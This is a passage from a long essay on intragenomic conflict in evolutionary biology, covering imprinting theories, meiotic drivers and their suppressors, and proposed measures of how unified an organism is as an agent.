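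Haig (2014) raises an objection that applies to both rivals. If everyone in a population has the same allele, the maternal and paternal copies are identical, so silencing one of them doesn't give the body a better match. Both theories therefore usually need lasting genetic variation at every gene that stays imprinted. The kinship theory doesn't, because the amount of a gene's product can matter even when everyone has the same allele. This makes it the more plausible explanation for genes that have remained imprinted over long periods of evolution.

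An older theory explains imprinting as protection against ovarian tumours. An unfertilized egg sometimes begins to develop inside the ovary, and silencing growth genes in eggs might prevent this from becoming dangerous. This benefit would not depend on how many mates a female has, and the theory does not explain why imprinted genes would affect suckling or sleep, so the evidence on those points favours the kinship theory. Another proposal is that the machinery for silencing genes began as a defence against foreign DNA. This is compatible with the kinship theory, because it concerns how imprinting originated, not why selection has maintained it.

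### The dispute over *Grb10*

The maternal copy of the mouse gene *Grb10* is active both in pups and in the mother's milk-producing tissue. Cowley and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison of its effects in pups and mothers by disabling that copy in the pup, the mother, or both, and weighing the pup.

| | Mother with active *Grb10* | Mother without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pup with active *Grb10* | Normal | Small |
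| Pup without it | Large | Normal |

The pup's weight is normal whenever pup and mother match, and Cowley and colleagues took this as support for coadaptation. Úbeda and Gardner (2015), in *Mother and Offspring in Conflict*, reply that conflict can produce the same results. If the gene reduces the pup's demand for milk and increases the mother's supply, removing it from both would leave the balance unchanged. They add that the coadaptation theory doesn't explain why the gene is imprinted in mothers. A mother's two copies are equally likely to be in her pup, so silencing one of them doesn't improve the match.

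Their own explanation depends on communal nests, where female mice feed one another's pups. If a mother is more closely related to the other pups through her father, selection on the gene copies she inherited from her mother should favour giving more milk to her own pups. Wolf, Cowley and Ward (2015), in *Coadaptation between Mother and Offspring*, answer that mothers in such nests don't seem to distinguish their own pups from others, so extra milk would benefit the whole nest. Imprinting in mothers may be left over from when they were pups. They have also extended the coadaptation theory to communal nests, where it would explain the imprinting if mothers were more closely related to each other through their own mothers, but nobody has the data to say which explanation is true.

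Until someone measures relatedness in these nests, the table gives little support to either side. Úbeda and Gardner inferred the mothers' relatedness from the way *Grb10* behaves, so they can't also use it as independent evidence for their explanation. Trivers makes the opposite assumption about mice to explain *Peg1* and *Peg3*, whose paternal copies are active and increase a mother's care for her own young. He attributes this to females living with sisters and other relatives to whom they are more closely related through their mothers. Both assumptions could hardly hold in the same population. Mokkonen and Crespi avoid the contradiction by treating the effect of *Peg1* and *Peg3* on mothers as a harmful side effect of low oxytocin, which may be right. But if kinship theorists can choose the pattern of relatedness to suit each gene, they can explain almost any result.

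### Whether imprinting divides the mind

Many imprinted genes are active in the brain, and some biologists have suggested that they explain why people can feel at odds with themselves. Trivers writes that we literally have "a paternal self and a maternal self" that are often in conflict. He gives the example of a woman deciding whether to have a child with her mother's brother's son. The genes she inherited from her mother have a relatedness of one quarter to this cousin, so each has a 5/8 chance of being in the child, instead of the usual 1/2. These genes gain even if inbreeding reduces the child's prospects by 5 per cent. The genes she inherited from her father are unrelated to the cousin, so the inbreeding only harms them. Trivers imagines the two sets of genes arguing for different decisions.

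Haig asks why people agonize over some decisions, when a computer designed to maximize fitness would calculate the value of each option and choose the best. He suggests that some inner conflict may be an illusion, some may result from the limits of what selection can achieve, and some may be real disagreement between parts of the mind with different ultimate ends. Imprinted genes could cause that disagreement.

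The most suggestive evidence comes from mouse embryos in which researchers mixed normal cells with cells whose genes all came from males or all from females. Embryos with more of the all-male cells developed larger bodies and smaller brains. The all-male cells were common in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, but not in the cortex. The all-female cells showed roughly the reverse pattern. Trivers pictures the cortex as caring about the family and the hypothalamus as hungry. Haig was more cautious, saying in 2006 that too little was known about these results for anything but wild speculation.

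Spurrett accepts the kinship theory but thinks that two conclusions people draw from it don't follow. The first is that genetic conflict should make people behave inconsistently. If paternal copies increase an infant's crying and maternal copies reduce it, the infant may cry more or less than would be best for its genes as a whole, but it will still have a definite tendency to cry. The fetus in Kennedy and Higginson's model also behaves consistently. Its genes have conflicting optima, yet it takes 0.8 of the resource in every contest with the same conditions.

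Spurrett's second objection is to the idea that each set of genes builds its own agent inside the mind. An imprinted gene might strengthen one desire or weaken another, but the result would still be a single set of desires with different strengths. Genes can conflict over how a brain is built without the finished brain being in conflict. Opposing processes in the brain also don't show that there are opposing interests. The body has separate sensors for heat and cold, for example, but both help to keep the person at a suitable temperature.

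This seems to me a convincing reply to Trivers's talk of two literal selves, but it leaves room for a more modest version of Haig's idea, which Spurrett himself considers plausible. The brain has partly separate systems for choosing what to do, such as habit and planning. If one system tended to promote behaviour that benefits paternal gene copies, and another tended to promote behaviour that benefits maternal copies, imprinted genes could alter the balance by making one system grow more than the other. The systems would not exist for the sake of either set of genes, but conflict between the two sets might contribute to a person's inner struggles. To test this, researchers would have to show that imprinted genes change the balance between two such systems, and that the change affects relatives on the mother's and father's sides differently. The mouse embryos show only that cells whose genes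 all come from males and cells whose genes all come from females end up in different parts of the brain.

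## Whether the rest of the genome suppresses selfish genes

Drivers and mitochondrial sterility genes gain at the expense of most of the genome. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that this imbalance protects the organism. A selfish gene that harms its carrier also reduces the transmission of nearly all the carrier's other genes, so a mutation at any of thousands of places in the genome could spread if it silenced the selfish gene. Leigh called these other genes the "parliament of genes". Each suppressor arises by chance in one gene, without coordination among the genes, and spreads only if its carriers leave more copies of it.

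In a later chapter of *Levels of Selection in Evolution*, Leigh explains that alleles on other chromosomes cannot "ride the distorter's coattails", because they reach the offspring independently of it. Suppose a distorter reaches 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring and harms those that inherit it. If a carrier also has a suppressor on another chromosome, only half of its offspring inherit the distorter, so the offspring that receive the suppressor are healthier, on average, than they would have been without it.

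### When a suppressor spreads

Scott and West built their model of a harmful driver to test Leigh's argument. The driver, which they call a trait distorter, shifts a trait by k from the value best for the organism. A larger shift increases the distorter's transmission advantage, t, but also the fraction of offspring that its carriers lose, c. As before, a rare distorter spreads when (1 + t)(1 − c) is greater than 1.

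They then add a suppressor on another chromosome. It silences the distorter completely but reduces the animal's fitness by a fraction s, perhaps because silencing takes energy or sometimes hits the wrong gene. Once every animal has the distorter, those with the suppressor have a fitness of 1 − s and the others have a fitness of 1 − c. The suppressor therefore spreads when

s < c

The transmission advantage does not affect this condition because by then no competing allele remains. Scott and West illustrate the model with s = 0.15, t = 0.87k and c = 0.9k^1.5.

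| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a carrier's offspring that inherit a rare distorter | 59 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Offspring that a carrier loses | 8 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Growth of a rare distorter per generation | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Fitness with the suppressor, relative to fitness without it, once all animals have the distorter | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Outcome | The distorter stays | The suppressor spreads and the distorter disappears |

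The stronger distorter disappears because it is no longer passed to extra offspring once the suppressor is common. Silencing it still lowers the fitness of animals that carry it, so the ordinary allele recovers. This outcome assumes that the suppressor is active only when the distorter is present. If the suppressor is always active, it spreads to every animal, and the silenced distorter can remain in the population without any effect.

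Suppressors also tend to eliminate strong distorters faster than weak ones, because the benefit of silencing a distorter grows with the harm it does.

### Why distorters may grow into the range of suppression

A distorter's strength can itself evolve. A mutant version that shifts the trait slightly further will spread if its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. In small steps, this continues until

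(1 − c) dt/dk = dc/dk

The left side is the distorter's gain from a slightly larger shift, and the right side is its loss. Scott and West use "target" for the value of k at which the two are equal.

One simulation of 2,000 individuals used s = 0.1, t = k and c = k/2. With these values, selection favours suppressors once k exceeds 0.2, and it pushes distorters well past that point, toward k = 1. Both distorters and suppressors became stronger at first, and then the distorters disappeared.

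This outcome depends on the parameter values. With those in the table, the target is about 0.301, while selection favours a suppressor only above about 0.303. A distorter that evolved in small steps would stop just short of that threshold, and the population would go on losing almost 15 per cent of its offspring. A larger mutation could still overshoot. For instance, a mutant with a k of 0.32 could replace a distorter with a k of 0.2. Its carriers would lose about 16 per cent of their offspring, enough for a suppressor to spread.

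Scott and West found the same general pattern in models of three particular conflicts. In the first, an X chromosome biases the sex ratio towards daughters. In the second, a gene that is active only when inherited from the mother makes its carrier help others more than is best for most of the carrier's genes. In the third, bacteria release a substance that benefits their neighbours, and a gene on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that can move between cells, raises production above the level that is best for the rest of the genome. Large distortions lasted only when suppression greatly reduced fitness and the target level of distortion was also high. In the last two models, the selfish gene benefits itself and harms the carrier's other genes by making the carrier help others more.

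### How much harm can remain

In the model, a distorter that escapes suppression can't harm its carriers more than suppression would. Suppression therefore protects the organism well only if it does little harm itself. If s were 0.01 instead of 0.15, the distorter in the table would escape only when k was below about 0.05.

Scott and West expect suppression to reduce an organism's fitness only slightly, because cells can silence a gene before they make any protein from it. Their main example is *Nmy*, which suppresses *Dox* this way in *Drosophila simulans*. They infer the small effect from how the suppressor works, and measuring its effect on fitness directly would give better evidence. Some suppressors may reduce fitness more, since restorer genes in plants seem to reduce it enough to keep them from spreading everywhere.

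The limit also applies to each distorter separately. Suppose ten distorters each shifted a different trait and reduced fitness by 1 per cent, and suppressing any one of them reduced fitness by 2 per cent. Selection would not favour suppressing any of them, but together they would reduce fitness by almost 10 per cent. Scott and West's whole-genome simulations don't test this possibility, because all the distorters in them act on the same trait.

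### When the right suppressor has not yet arisen

Those simulations address a different problem, the delay before a suitable suppressor appears. Scott and West divide the genome into a "cabal", the genes that would gain from a particular distortion, and a "commonwealth", which contains the rest. Let θ be the cabal's share of the genome, d the rate at which each gene in the cabal produces new distorters, and u the rate at which each gene in the commonwealth produces new suppressors. If genes spread quickly once they arise, the average distortion over evolutionary time is

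k × θd / ((1 − θ)u)

The fraction after k is the share of time that a distorter is active. It equals the average wait for a suppressor divided by the average time between distorters. Genome size and the general mutation rate cancel out because they speed up the appearance of distorters and suppressors equally.

Scott and West estimate that the X chromosomes and mitochondria, which could gain from a surplus of daughters, contain about 4 per cent of a woman's genes. With θ at 0.04 and k at 0.4, if suppressors and distorters arose equally often per gene, a distorter would be active about 4 per cent of the time and the average distortion would be about 0.017. If suppressors arose one-tenth as often as distorters, those figures would rise to 42 per cent and 0.17. In Scott and West's examples, suppressors arise at least as often per gene as distorters. That may be optimistic, since a suppressor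 often has to recognize one particular distorter.

The formula assumes that only one distorter is present at a time. Scott and West relaxed this assumption by simulating populations in which distorters and suppressors arose at random and several could coexist. The formula still predicted distortion well for small cabals. When the cabal approached half the genome, distortion could be higher or lower than predicted, depending partly on whether a suppressor that evolved against one distorter also weakened others. Most cabals seem to be far smaller than that.

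A cabal can't exceed half the genome in this model because Scott and West identify the individual with the majority interest among its genes. The majority's success is therefore partly the organism's success by definition. This matters little when most genes gain from whatever gives the organism more offspring, as with an even sex ratio. But the majority's success gives less support to Okasha's view when the majority interest is a compromise between maternal and paternal interests, because the genes behind the trait still have different optima.

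### Genes that distort transmission without shifting a trait

Scott and West leave transposable elements and drivers such as Segregation Distorter out of the model, because selection on these genes, too, favours removing any incidental harm to the organism. But harming the organism is sometimes part of how a driver gains its advantage.

A male mouse with the t-haplotype loses offspring to rival males partly because the half of his sperm that lack it swim badly. The t-haplotype could not avoid this loss without giving up its advantage over those sperm. Selection on genes elsewhere in the genome would favour repairing the sperm, so there is a conflict by Gardner and Úbeda's definition.

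Scott and West count an X chromosome that kills rival sperm as a trait distorter because it changes the sex ratio, but they do not count an ordinary chromosome that kills rival sperm. Yet the number of working sperm a male makes is also a trait, and it can affect how many offspring he has. Their distinction helps to explain why a sperm-killing ordinary chromosome needn't alter an animal's foraging or parental care, but it does not show that all the animal's traits serve one goal.

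Leigh's argument can still apply to such drivers. In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) asked whether their suppressors are more likely to arise on other chromosomes or near the driver. In Veller's model, the driver harms only animals with two copies, which keeps it at an intermediate frequency, and suppression itself does not reduce fitness. Even so, most new suppressors disappear by chance while they are rare.

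Suppose the driver is passed to 52.5 per cent of a carrier's offspring, and animals with two copies lose 10 per cent of their fitness. A new suppressor then has about a 1 in 40 chance of becoming established if it is on the rival chromosome, right beside the driver's position, but about 1 in 400 if it is on another chromosome. A suppressor on the rival chromosome avoids losing transmission to the driver, while one on another chromosome benefits only because its carriers' offspring are healthier.

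A suppressor on another chromosome has roughly 2t times the chance of one beside the driver, so strong drive favours suppressors on other chromosomes. If chromosomes never exchanged segments, a species would need more than 1 + 1/(2t) pairs of equal-sized chromosomes before most suppressors came from other chromosomes. That means at least 12 pairs when t is 0.05, but only two when t is 0.8. When drive is weak, a few genes near the driver may therefore do more to restore fair inheritance than the majority of the genome.

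### Defences already in place

Some features of organisms limit conflict before a new selfish gene appears. Fair meiosis is the most general. Leigh suggests that suppressors of past drivers have closed off most of the ways to bias meiosis. As evidence, he notes that it is hard to breed animals for a different sex ratio when chromosomes determine their sex.

B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that a fly can do without, and the ones studied in *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster* (Hanlon and Hawley, 2023) do not normally drive. When females lacked a working copy of *matrimony*, a gene that helps regulate meiosis, and also carried a particular rearranged chromosome, they passed on the B chromosomes more often than fair meiosis would allow. Normal female meiosis therefore seems to include something that prevents this bias.

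Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues looked for unfair transmission in 41,189 sperm from 25 men (*A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, 2022). The results closely matched what fair transmission would produce. But even with 1,000 sperm from one man, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the study could miss a small bias. It would also miss a driver that, like the t-haplotype, makes sperm without it swim badly, if those sperm were still in the sample.

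Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, is another defence. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, studied drivers that kill animals with two copies. Genes that suppress such a driver always increase, but genes that strengthen it increase only if they are close enough to be passed on with it. Recombination separates these strengthening genes from the driver. Successful drivers often have inversions that prevent this, as SR and the t-haplotype do. *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* describes two overlapping inversions in the main African variant of Segregation Distorter. The inversions suggest that recombination impedes drive, but not that it evolved to do so, since sex and recombination have other possible benefits.

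However, fair meiosis isn't always best for the organism. In the earlier example where only animals with one copy each of alleles A and B survive, half the young die in every generation under fair meiosis. If males put A in all their sperm and females put B in all their eggs, all the young would survive.

*On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation* (Úbeda and Haig, 2005) shows that selection can favour genes on other chromosomes that move transmission in this direction. An earlier proof that selection on such genes always favours fair transmission assumed that a driver's transmission rate is the same in males and females, but Úbeda and Haig found no known driver on an ordinary chromosome that met this assumption. The advantage can be very small at first, because a new gene may have to bias transmission through both sperm and eggs, in opposite directions. That may help explain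 why this arrangement is rare.

Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits a different conflict, the one among mitochondria. Leigh notes that if sperm and eggs both contributed mitochondria, the two sets could compete inside the fertilized egg and endanger it. If all of them come from the mother, they usually differ less, and selection acts mainly on how well whole cells and organisms do. Leigh adds that mitochondria don't move between cells, which has the same effect. The evidence is mostly that inheritance from one parent is so common and that the theory gives it a clear benefit. But this form of inheritance only prevents conflict among mitochondria, and it creates the conflict with nuclear genes that leads to male sterility in plants.

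### How well the evidence fits

Scott and West find the best evidence that the rest of the genome suppresses selfish genes in driving X chromosomes. Biologists have found suppressors in most species with a driving X. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distortion also have more suppression. In experiments with that species and *Drosophila mediopunctata*, populations with a driving X evolved suppression, and suppression has sometimes reduced a driver's frequency in the wild. In another study, a suppressor of a male-killing element spread through a population in about five generations.

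These observations show that suppressors can evolve quickly, but they are weaker evidence that strong distorters are more likely than weak ones to be suppressed. Populations with a common distorter would probably evolve more suppression even if a distorter's strength had no effect on whether it was suppressed. A better test would compare many distorters with different effects on fitness.

The clearest difficulty for the idea that the rest of the genome suppresses drivers is SR, a selfish chromosome in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it have almost no sons, yet it has no known suppressor. Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026), in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, conclude from its evolutionary history that it was probably suppressed in the past and then escaped. This supports the idea that the rest of the genome responds to drivers, but also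 shows that the response can fail.

A suppressor can also be uncommon. Lyth, Gill and Manser (2025), in *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, studied another driving X in North Africa and found suppression in only about 13.5 per cent of their wild-derived sample. The suppressor may still be spreading, or it may be held back because it reduces the fitness of flies that carry it. We can't tell which from the frequency alone.

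A driver's failure to take over doesn't show that suppressors stopped it, either. In maize, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 is passed to 70 to 83 per cent of a female carrier's offspring, but only about 6 per cent of maize lines have it. Presgraves and colleagues attribute this balance to the poor seed production and poor pollen of plants with two copies. Fertility losses like these limit the driver's spread, but they don't remove the harm it does.

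Counting known drivers can't show how often suppression succeeds, because drivers with visible effects are the easiest to find, which makes unsuppressed ones seem more common than they are. Biologists usually find suppressed drivers only by crossing different populations or species. Even those crosses would miss distorters that disappeared after being suppressed, which Scott and West's model predicts will happen to many.

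Scott and West claim only that suppression is the usual outcome, so one exception such as SR doesn't refute them. The title of their chapter in *The Paradox of the Organism*, "Resolving the Paradox of the Organism with Inclusive Fitness", suggests a stronger claim. Their argument would be seriously weakened if, across many species, distorters that greatly reduced fitness were no more likely to be suppressed than those with slight effects, or if suppressors generally reduced fitness about as much as the distortion they prevented.

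To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure separately how much suppression reduces fitness. Otherwise, they could explain any surviving distorter by assuming that suppressing it would reduce fitness too much. They would also need a less biased sample of drivers. Presgraves and colleagues think biologists now know enough to search for drivers directly in genome sequences, which could reveal some that have no visible effect on the organism.

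## How much conflict an organism can contain and still be treated as one agent

The rest of the genome does not suppress every selfish gene. In Scott and West's model, a selfish gene can persist if it harms its carriers less than suppressing it would, so most organisms probably contain some conflict. Okasha says only that conflict must be "largely absent" before biologists can treat an organism as an agent. Biologists need a way to measure conflict to set a more exact limit.

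The biologists Martijn Schenkel, Manus Patten and Arvid Ågren published a framework in *Biology & Philosophy* that turns Okasha's condition into a matter of degree (Ågren 2025). A collection of parts counts as an individual to the extent that the parts' fitness interests agree. The parts can be cells as well as genes, since Patten and colleagues had argued in their 2023 review that both can have interests that differ from the organism's. Schenkel says the framework covers different kinds of collective, so it should allow comparisons between an animal and an insect colony.

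The framework measures unity in two ways. Fitness unity reflects how far internal conflict threatens the organism's status as a fitness maximizer. Trait unity reflects how much the best value of a trait differs between parts of the organism.

### A fetus and a fly

Two rough formulas, which are illustrations and not taken from the paper, are enough to show how these ideas differ:

trait unity = 1 − (distance between the two parts' best values) / (range of possible values)

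fitness unity = (organism's fitness at the value best for one part) / (organism's fitness at its own best value)

Both fitness figures equal 1 when the parts agree. If each part's best value harms the organism, the lower figure corresponds to the greater threat.

The fetus in Kennedy and Higginson's model shares a resource with a sibling that has a different father. A share of 2/3 is best for its maternal gene copies, and the whole resource is best for its paternal copies. The best values are a third of the range apart, so trait unity is about 0.67. The fetus's own inclusive fitness, if it receives a share y, is

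1 − (1 − y)² + ¼(1 − y²)

The fetus's fitness is 1.05 at its best share, 0.8. It falls to 1.03 at the maternal optimum and to 1 at the paternal one. Even if the paternal copies had complete control, the fetus would keep 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent, of its best possible fitness.

A male fly with a driving X chromosome gives a different result. Suppose he has a fixed number of offspring and the population contains R females for every male. A son then leaves R times as many offspring as a daughter, on average. When R is even slightly above 1, having only sons is best for the male's ordinary genes, while having only daughters is always best for his X. The two optima are as far apart as possible, so trait unity is zero. A male with only daughters has 1/R of the maximum number of grandchildren, so fitness unity is 0.91 with 11 females to every ten males, but 0.33 with three females to every male.

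A small disagreement over a trait can also accompany a large threat to fitness. Suppose the driver in the earlier example spreads by shifting a trait by only 5 per cent of its range, yet leaves its carriers with 30 per cent fewer offspring.

| Case | Trait unity | Fitness unity |
|---|---|---|
| Fetus sharing with a half-sibling | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Male fly, 11 females to 10 males | 0 | 0.91 |
| Male fly, 3 females to 1 male | 0 | 0.33 |
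| Driver that shifts a trait slightly at a high cost | 0.95 | 0.70 |

When trait unity is low, biologists may need to know which genes control a trait before they can predict it. Low fitness unity is more serious, since one part could then prevent the organism from doing anything close to what is best for it. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren accept that conflict can become so disruptive that it no longer makes sense to call something an individual. They would then describe it as a compromise among competing parts.

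When the population's sex ratio is even (R = 1), the fly's ordinary genes do equally well whatever the sex of his offspring, so they gain nothing by opposing the X. The conflict appears as soon as females outnumber males, as happens when a driver spreads. An animal's fitness unity therefore depends partly on the population it lives in. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren, in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, argue more generally that a species' ecology can weaken or remove the fitness losses that normally limit selfish elements. One of their examples is reproductive compensation, in which surviving offspring benefit from the deaths of others, as in Okasha's example of the pup-killing mouse.

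### Disagreement and actual harm

Both numbers describe what would happen if one part's interests prevailed, which they may not. Queller and Strassmann (2018) distinguish potential conflict, which is a difference in interests, from the actual conflict that biologists observe. In *Formalizing the paradox of the organism* (2022), a talk about a preliminary version of the framework, Schenkel similarly distinguished the parts' differing agendas from the mechanisms by which they pursue them. A male fly whose driver is completely suppressed still has genes with opposed interests, but he has a normal number of sons.

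Actual conflict can also do harm that neither formula captures. When the contest inside the fetus is moderately risky, it ends with the share that is best for the fetus, 0.8, so we would see perfect unity if we looked only at the share. But the contest itself lowers the fetus's fitness by 0.044, about 4 per cent of its maximum.

Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, model how much harm of this kind could build up over many generations. They start from Fisher's 1930 model, in which each trait is a dimension of a space, the organism is a point in it, and the best possible combination of traits, the optimum, is another point. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction and spreads if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. They add a second optimum, so that some mutations spread if they bring the organism closer to the first and others if they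 bring it closer to the second.

One definition of the intensity of conflict is the chance that the next mutation to benefit one side will harm the other. Suppose a pup's best birth weight is 10 units for its maternal gene copies and 11 for its paternal copies. When the pup weighs between 10 and 11, every change that helps one side harms the other, so the intensity is 1. If the pup weighs 13, both sides would gain from a lighter pup, so the intensity is lower.

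The weight can move far outside the range between the maternal optimum of 10 and the paternal optimum of 11. Starting from 10.9, a mutation in a maternal copy can take the weight to 9.2, which is 0.8 from the maternal optimum instead of 0.9. A paternal mutation can then take it to 12.7, which is 1.7 from the paternal optimum instead of 1.8, and another maternal mutation can take it to 7.4. Rautiala and Gardner call this hyper-maladaptation, since the result is bad for both the maternal and paternal copies. If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to put the weight outside the two optima as between them.

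We can check this for a pup that weighs 10.9. A successful maternal mutation can change its weight to anything between 9.1 and 10.9, and half of that interval is below 10. A successful paternal mutation can change it to anything between 10.9 and 11.1, and half of that interval is above 11.

The assumption that all mutations are equally likely matters a great deal. A mutation that moves birth weight past an optimum must leave it closer to that optimum than it was before, so it can overshoot by at most half the size of the change. If mutations change birth weight by at most 0.2 units, a pup that starts between the two optima will never be more than 0.1 units outside them. Large departures therefore need large mutations, and the model doesn't show how often these occur in real genes.

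### When conflict spreads to other traits

Rautiala and Gardner's second result bears more directly on Okasha's condition. Conflict over one trait can harm other traits over which there is no conflict, an effect they call para-maladaptation. Suppose a pup's weight is 1 unit from the maternal optimum and its eyesight is perfect. A maternal mutation moves the weight to within 0.2 of that optimum but also shifts eyesight by 0.9. The pup's combined distance from the maternal optimum for both traits is now √(0.2² + 0.9²), or about 0.92, which is less than 1, so the mutation spreads. Such side effects would shrink as the organism approached a single optimum, but when there are two, the organism is repeatedly far from one side's optimum or the other's, so mutations with large side effects continue to succeed.

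In the simulations, the average error in each trait stayed roughly constant as the number of traits rose. The overall error therefore grew with about the square root of that number, so an organism with four traits was about twice as far from its optimum as one with a single trait. With two or more traits and two equally powerful sides, the average distance from each optimum was greater than the distance between the optima. Each side would therefore have done better if the other had permanent control. But selection doesn't favour giving up control, because doing so makes a side worse off at the next step.

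In Rautiala and Gardner's model, the harm was greatest when the two sides had equal power. This complicates Gardner and Úbeda's point that equal influence produces a compromise at the organism's own optimum. By symmetry, the trait's long-run average in the model is still the midpoint, but at any given time the organism may be far from it. If this happens in nature, predictions based on the whole organism could be right on average across many species but wrong for most of them individually.

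However, para-maladaptation disappears in the model if each mutation affects only one trait, an arrangement biologists call modularity. Traits without conflict then reach their optima and stay there. Real organisms are presumably somewhere between the two extremes. How modular they are matters for the suggestion that we apply Okasha's condition one trait at a time. A biologist can treat the fly as an agent when studying its courtship, but not when studying its sperm, only if mutations that affect sperm have little effect on courtship.

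Some biologists treat a social insect colony as a single organism when it gathers food, because its members' interests largely agree, but not when it divides food between male and female young. Rautiala and Gardner's model implies that conflict over this division could also make the colony worse at foraging, unless different mutations affect the two activities.

Conflict can also disappear if genes lack the information that divides them. If the fetus's gene copies carried no marks of their parental origin, a share of 0.8 would be best for all of them, trait unity would be 1, and the contest would no longer cause a loss of 0.044. *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* (2014) concludes that suppressing divisive information may matter as much as suppressing selection within the organism. Fair meiosis suppresses this selection but not the divisive information.

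### How much of the body conflict shapes

It would be useful to know what share of an organism's traits conflict has altered. Two figures might seem to answer this, but they give very different results. Transposable elements and their remains make up nearly half of human DNA, which would put the influence of conflict at about 50 per cent. Counting imprinted genes instead would put it at 1 per cent or less. *Social life & genomic imprinting* (Khan 2006) estimated that a typical mammal has perhaps 200 of them, and Wilkins later counted just over 50 in humans, out of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

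Neither the share of the genome made up of transposable elements nor the number of imprinted genes measures an effect on the body. Most human transposable elements are broken copies that can no longer move, so their share of the genome mainly reflects how successfully they copied themselves in the past. A copy may have no effect on any trait, but a single new one can cause serious disease if it lands inside an important gene. The number of imprinted genes is misleading because a few genes can have large effects, as *Igf2* does on the size of newborn mice, and because some genes may be imprinted for reasons unrelated to conflict.

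The measured effect of a gene differs from the effect of the conflict it is part of. By Trivers's estimates, *Igf2* makes a newborn mouse 40 per cent larger and *Igf2r* makes it 30 per cent smaller. If these effects multiply, the two genes together reduce the mouse's weight by only about 2 per cent (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98). Experiments that disable one of the genes measure how strong the opposing effects are, but not how far a normal mouse is from the weight that would be best for it.

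Disorders are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rautiala and Gardner cite work linking conflict to growth and fertility disorders and to childhood cancers, and suggest that evenly matched opponents might help explain why many imprinting disorders are so severe. But a child with Prader-Willi syndrome has lost genes that most people have, so the syndrome's severity doesn't show how much conflict harms everyone else's health, though it fits the idea that development depends on a balance between strong opposing effects.

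Kennedy and Higginson note that theorists have predicted conflict between maternal and paternal gene copies over traits as varied as menopause, sleep, dispersal and language. These predictions identify traits for which the two copies have different optima, but they don't measure how much the conflict affects each trait. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know the trait's actual value and the value best for the organism, and then show that the gap closes when they remove the conflict.

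They can come close to this in a few cases. A male fly without the SR chromosome has a normal number of sons, and a male-sterile plant with the right restorer makes pollen. The effects are enormous in the individuals concerned, but this kind of male sterility is rare across flowering plant species, though common within some populations. Any single percentage for "the phenotype" would depend heavily on whether we counted species, individuals or traits, and on how we weighted an eye against a sex ratio. *Contextual organismality* similarly notes that fitness is the only measure of cooperation and conflict common to all living systems.

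### What successful predictions can show

Behavioural ecologists have explained a great deal by assuming that animals act to maximize their own fitness. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, reason that because bodies and genomes work so well, some processes must resolve or limit conflict. This seems right as far as it goes, since if most genes regularly pulled most traits away from the organism's optimum, it would be hard to explain how animals have such good eyes or choose their food so efficiently.

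The successful predictions made by treating organisms as agents come largely from traits over which there is little reason to expect conflict between genes. A crow that chooses a heavier walnut benefits nearly all its genes, so an experiment on this choice would probably give the same result even if those genes were in conflict over, say, the care of half-siblings. Traits that affect relatives or the sex of offspring would provide a better test. Even for these traits, a correct prediction may not show that the genes have the same interests, because opposed genes with equal influence can produce the trait value that is best for the organism.

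Suppressed conflict adds a further bias because it leaves the organism looking unified. A survey of the thale cress from Tajikistan, for example, would find normal pollen and miss the hidden sterility gene. Whether that gene counts against the plant's unity depends on what we want to explain. If we treat the plant as an agent trying to reproduce, we correctly predict its normal pollen. But we need to know about the hidden gene to explain why the plant has a restorer gene, or to predict what will happen to its hybrid offspring. The success of whole-organism predictions is therefore good evidence that conflict seldom ruins the traits biologists usually study, but much weaker evidence that conflict has been rare in the history of those traits.

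### Whether there is a threshold

The strictest threshold is zero internal selection, the only level at which Gardner and Grafen could give a full mathematical justification for treating a group as a maximizer. Hardly any sexual organism would meet this threshold if we counted every gene.

We could also ask which level of selection is stronger. *Contextual organismality* attributes to Gardner and Grafen a test of whether selection between groups overwhelms selection within them, although they require more than this before a group counts as a maximizer. For the driver whose spread illustrated Price's equation, selection within bodies outweighed selection between them, so the animal would fail this test at that place on the chromosome. At thousands of other places, where meiosis is fair, selection within the body contributes nothing. Whether the whole animal passes depends on how we combine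 the results from all these places, which Price's equation doesn't specify.

Clarke has also set out to build a quantitative measure of individuality, because biologists who count the wrong things as individuals will mismeasure fitness. This is a practical reason to choose carefully what to count, but it does not require a sharp boundary.

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "individuality" means. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats individuality as increasing as the parts' inclusive fitness interests coincide more closely, with full organisms at the extreme. It contrasts this view with that of the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who reserves the term for a more narrowly defined condition. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* also bases individuality on common interest, but accepts that immunologists or developmental biologists may need other criteria.

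A threshold would be more than a convention if something changed abruptly when conflict reached a certain level. Some models have such points. For instance, a rare driver spreads only if its transmission advantage outweighs the harm it does, and in Rautiala and Gardner's model the two sides reach a point where each would be better off surrendering. Patten, in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, argues that internal conflict may even promote the breakup of a collective into its parts, reversing the process by which individuals first evolved. If breakup reliably began at some level of fitness unity, that level would be a natural place to draw the line, but nobody has shown that breakup begins at any such level.

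Any fixed threshold looks arbitrary when applied to the fly. If we required a fitness unity of at least 0.9, a male with a driving X would qualify as an agent in a population with 21 females to every 20 males, where his score is 0.95. The same male, with the same genes and body, would fail in a population with five females to every four males, where his score is 0.8.

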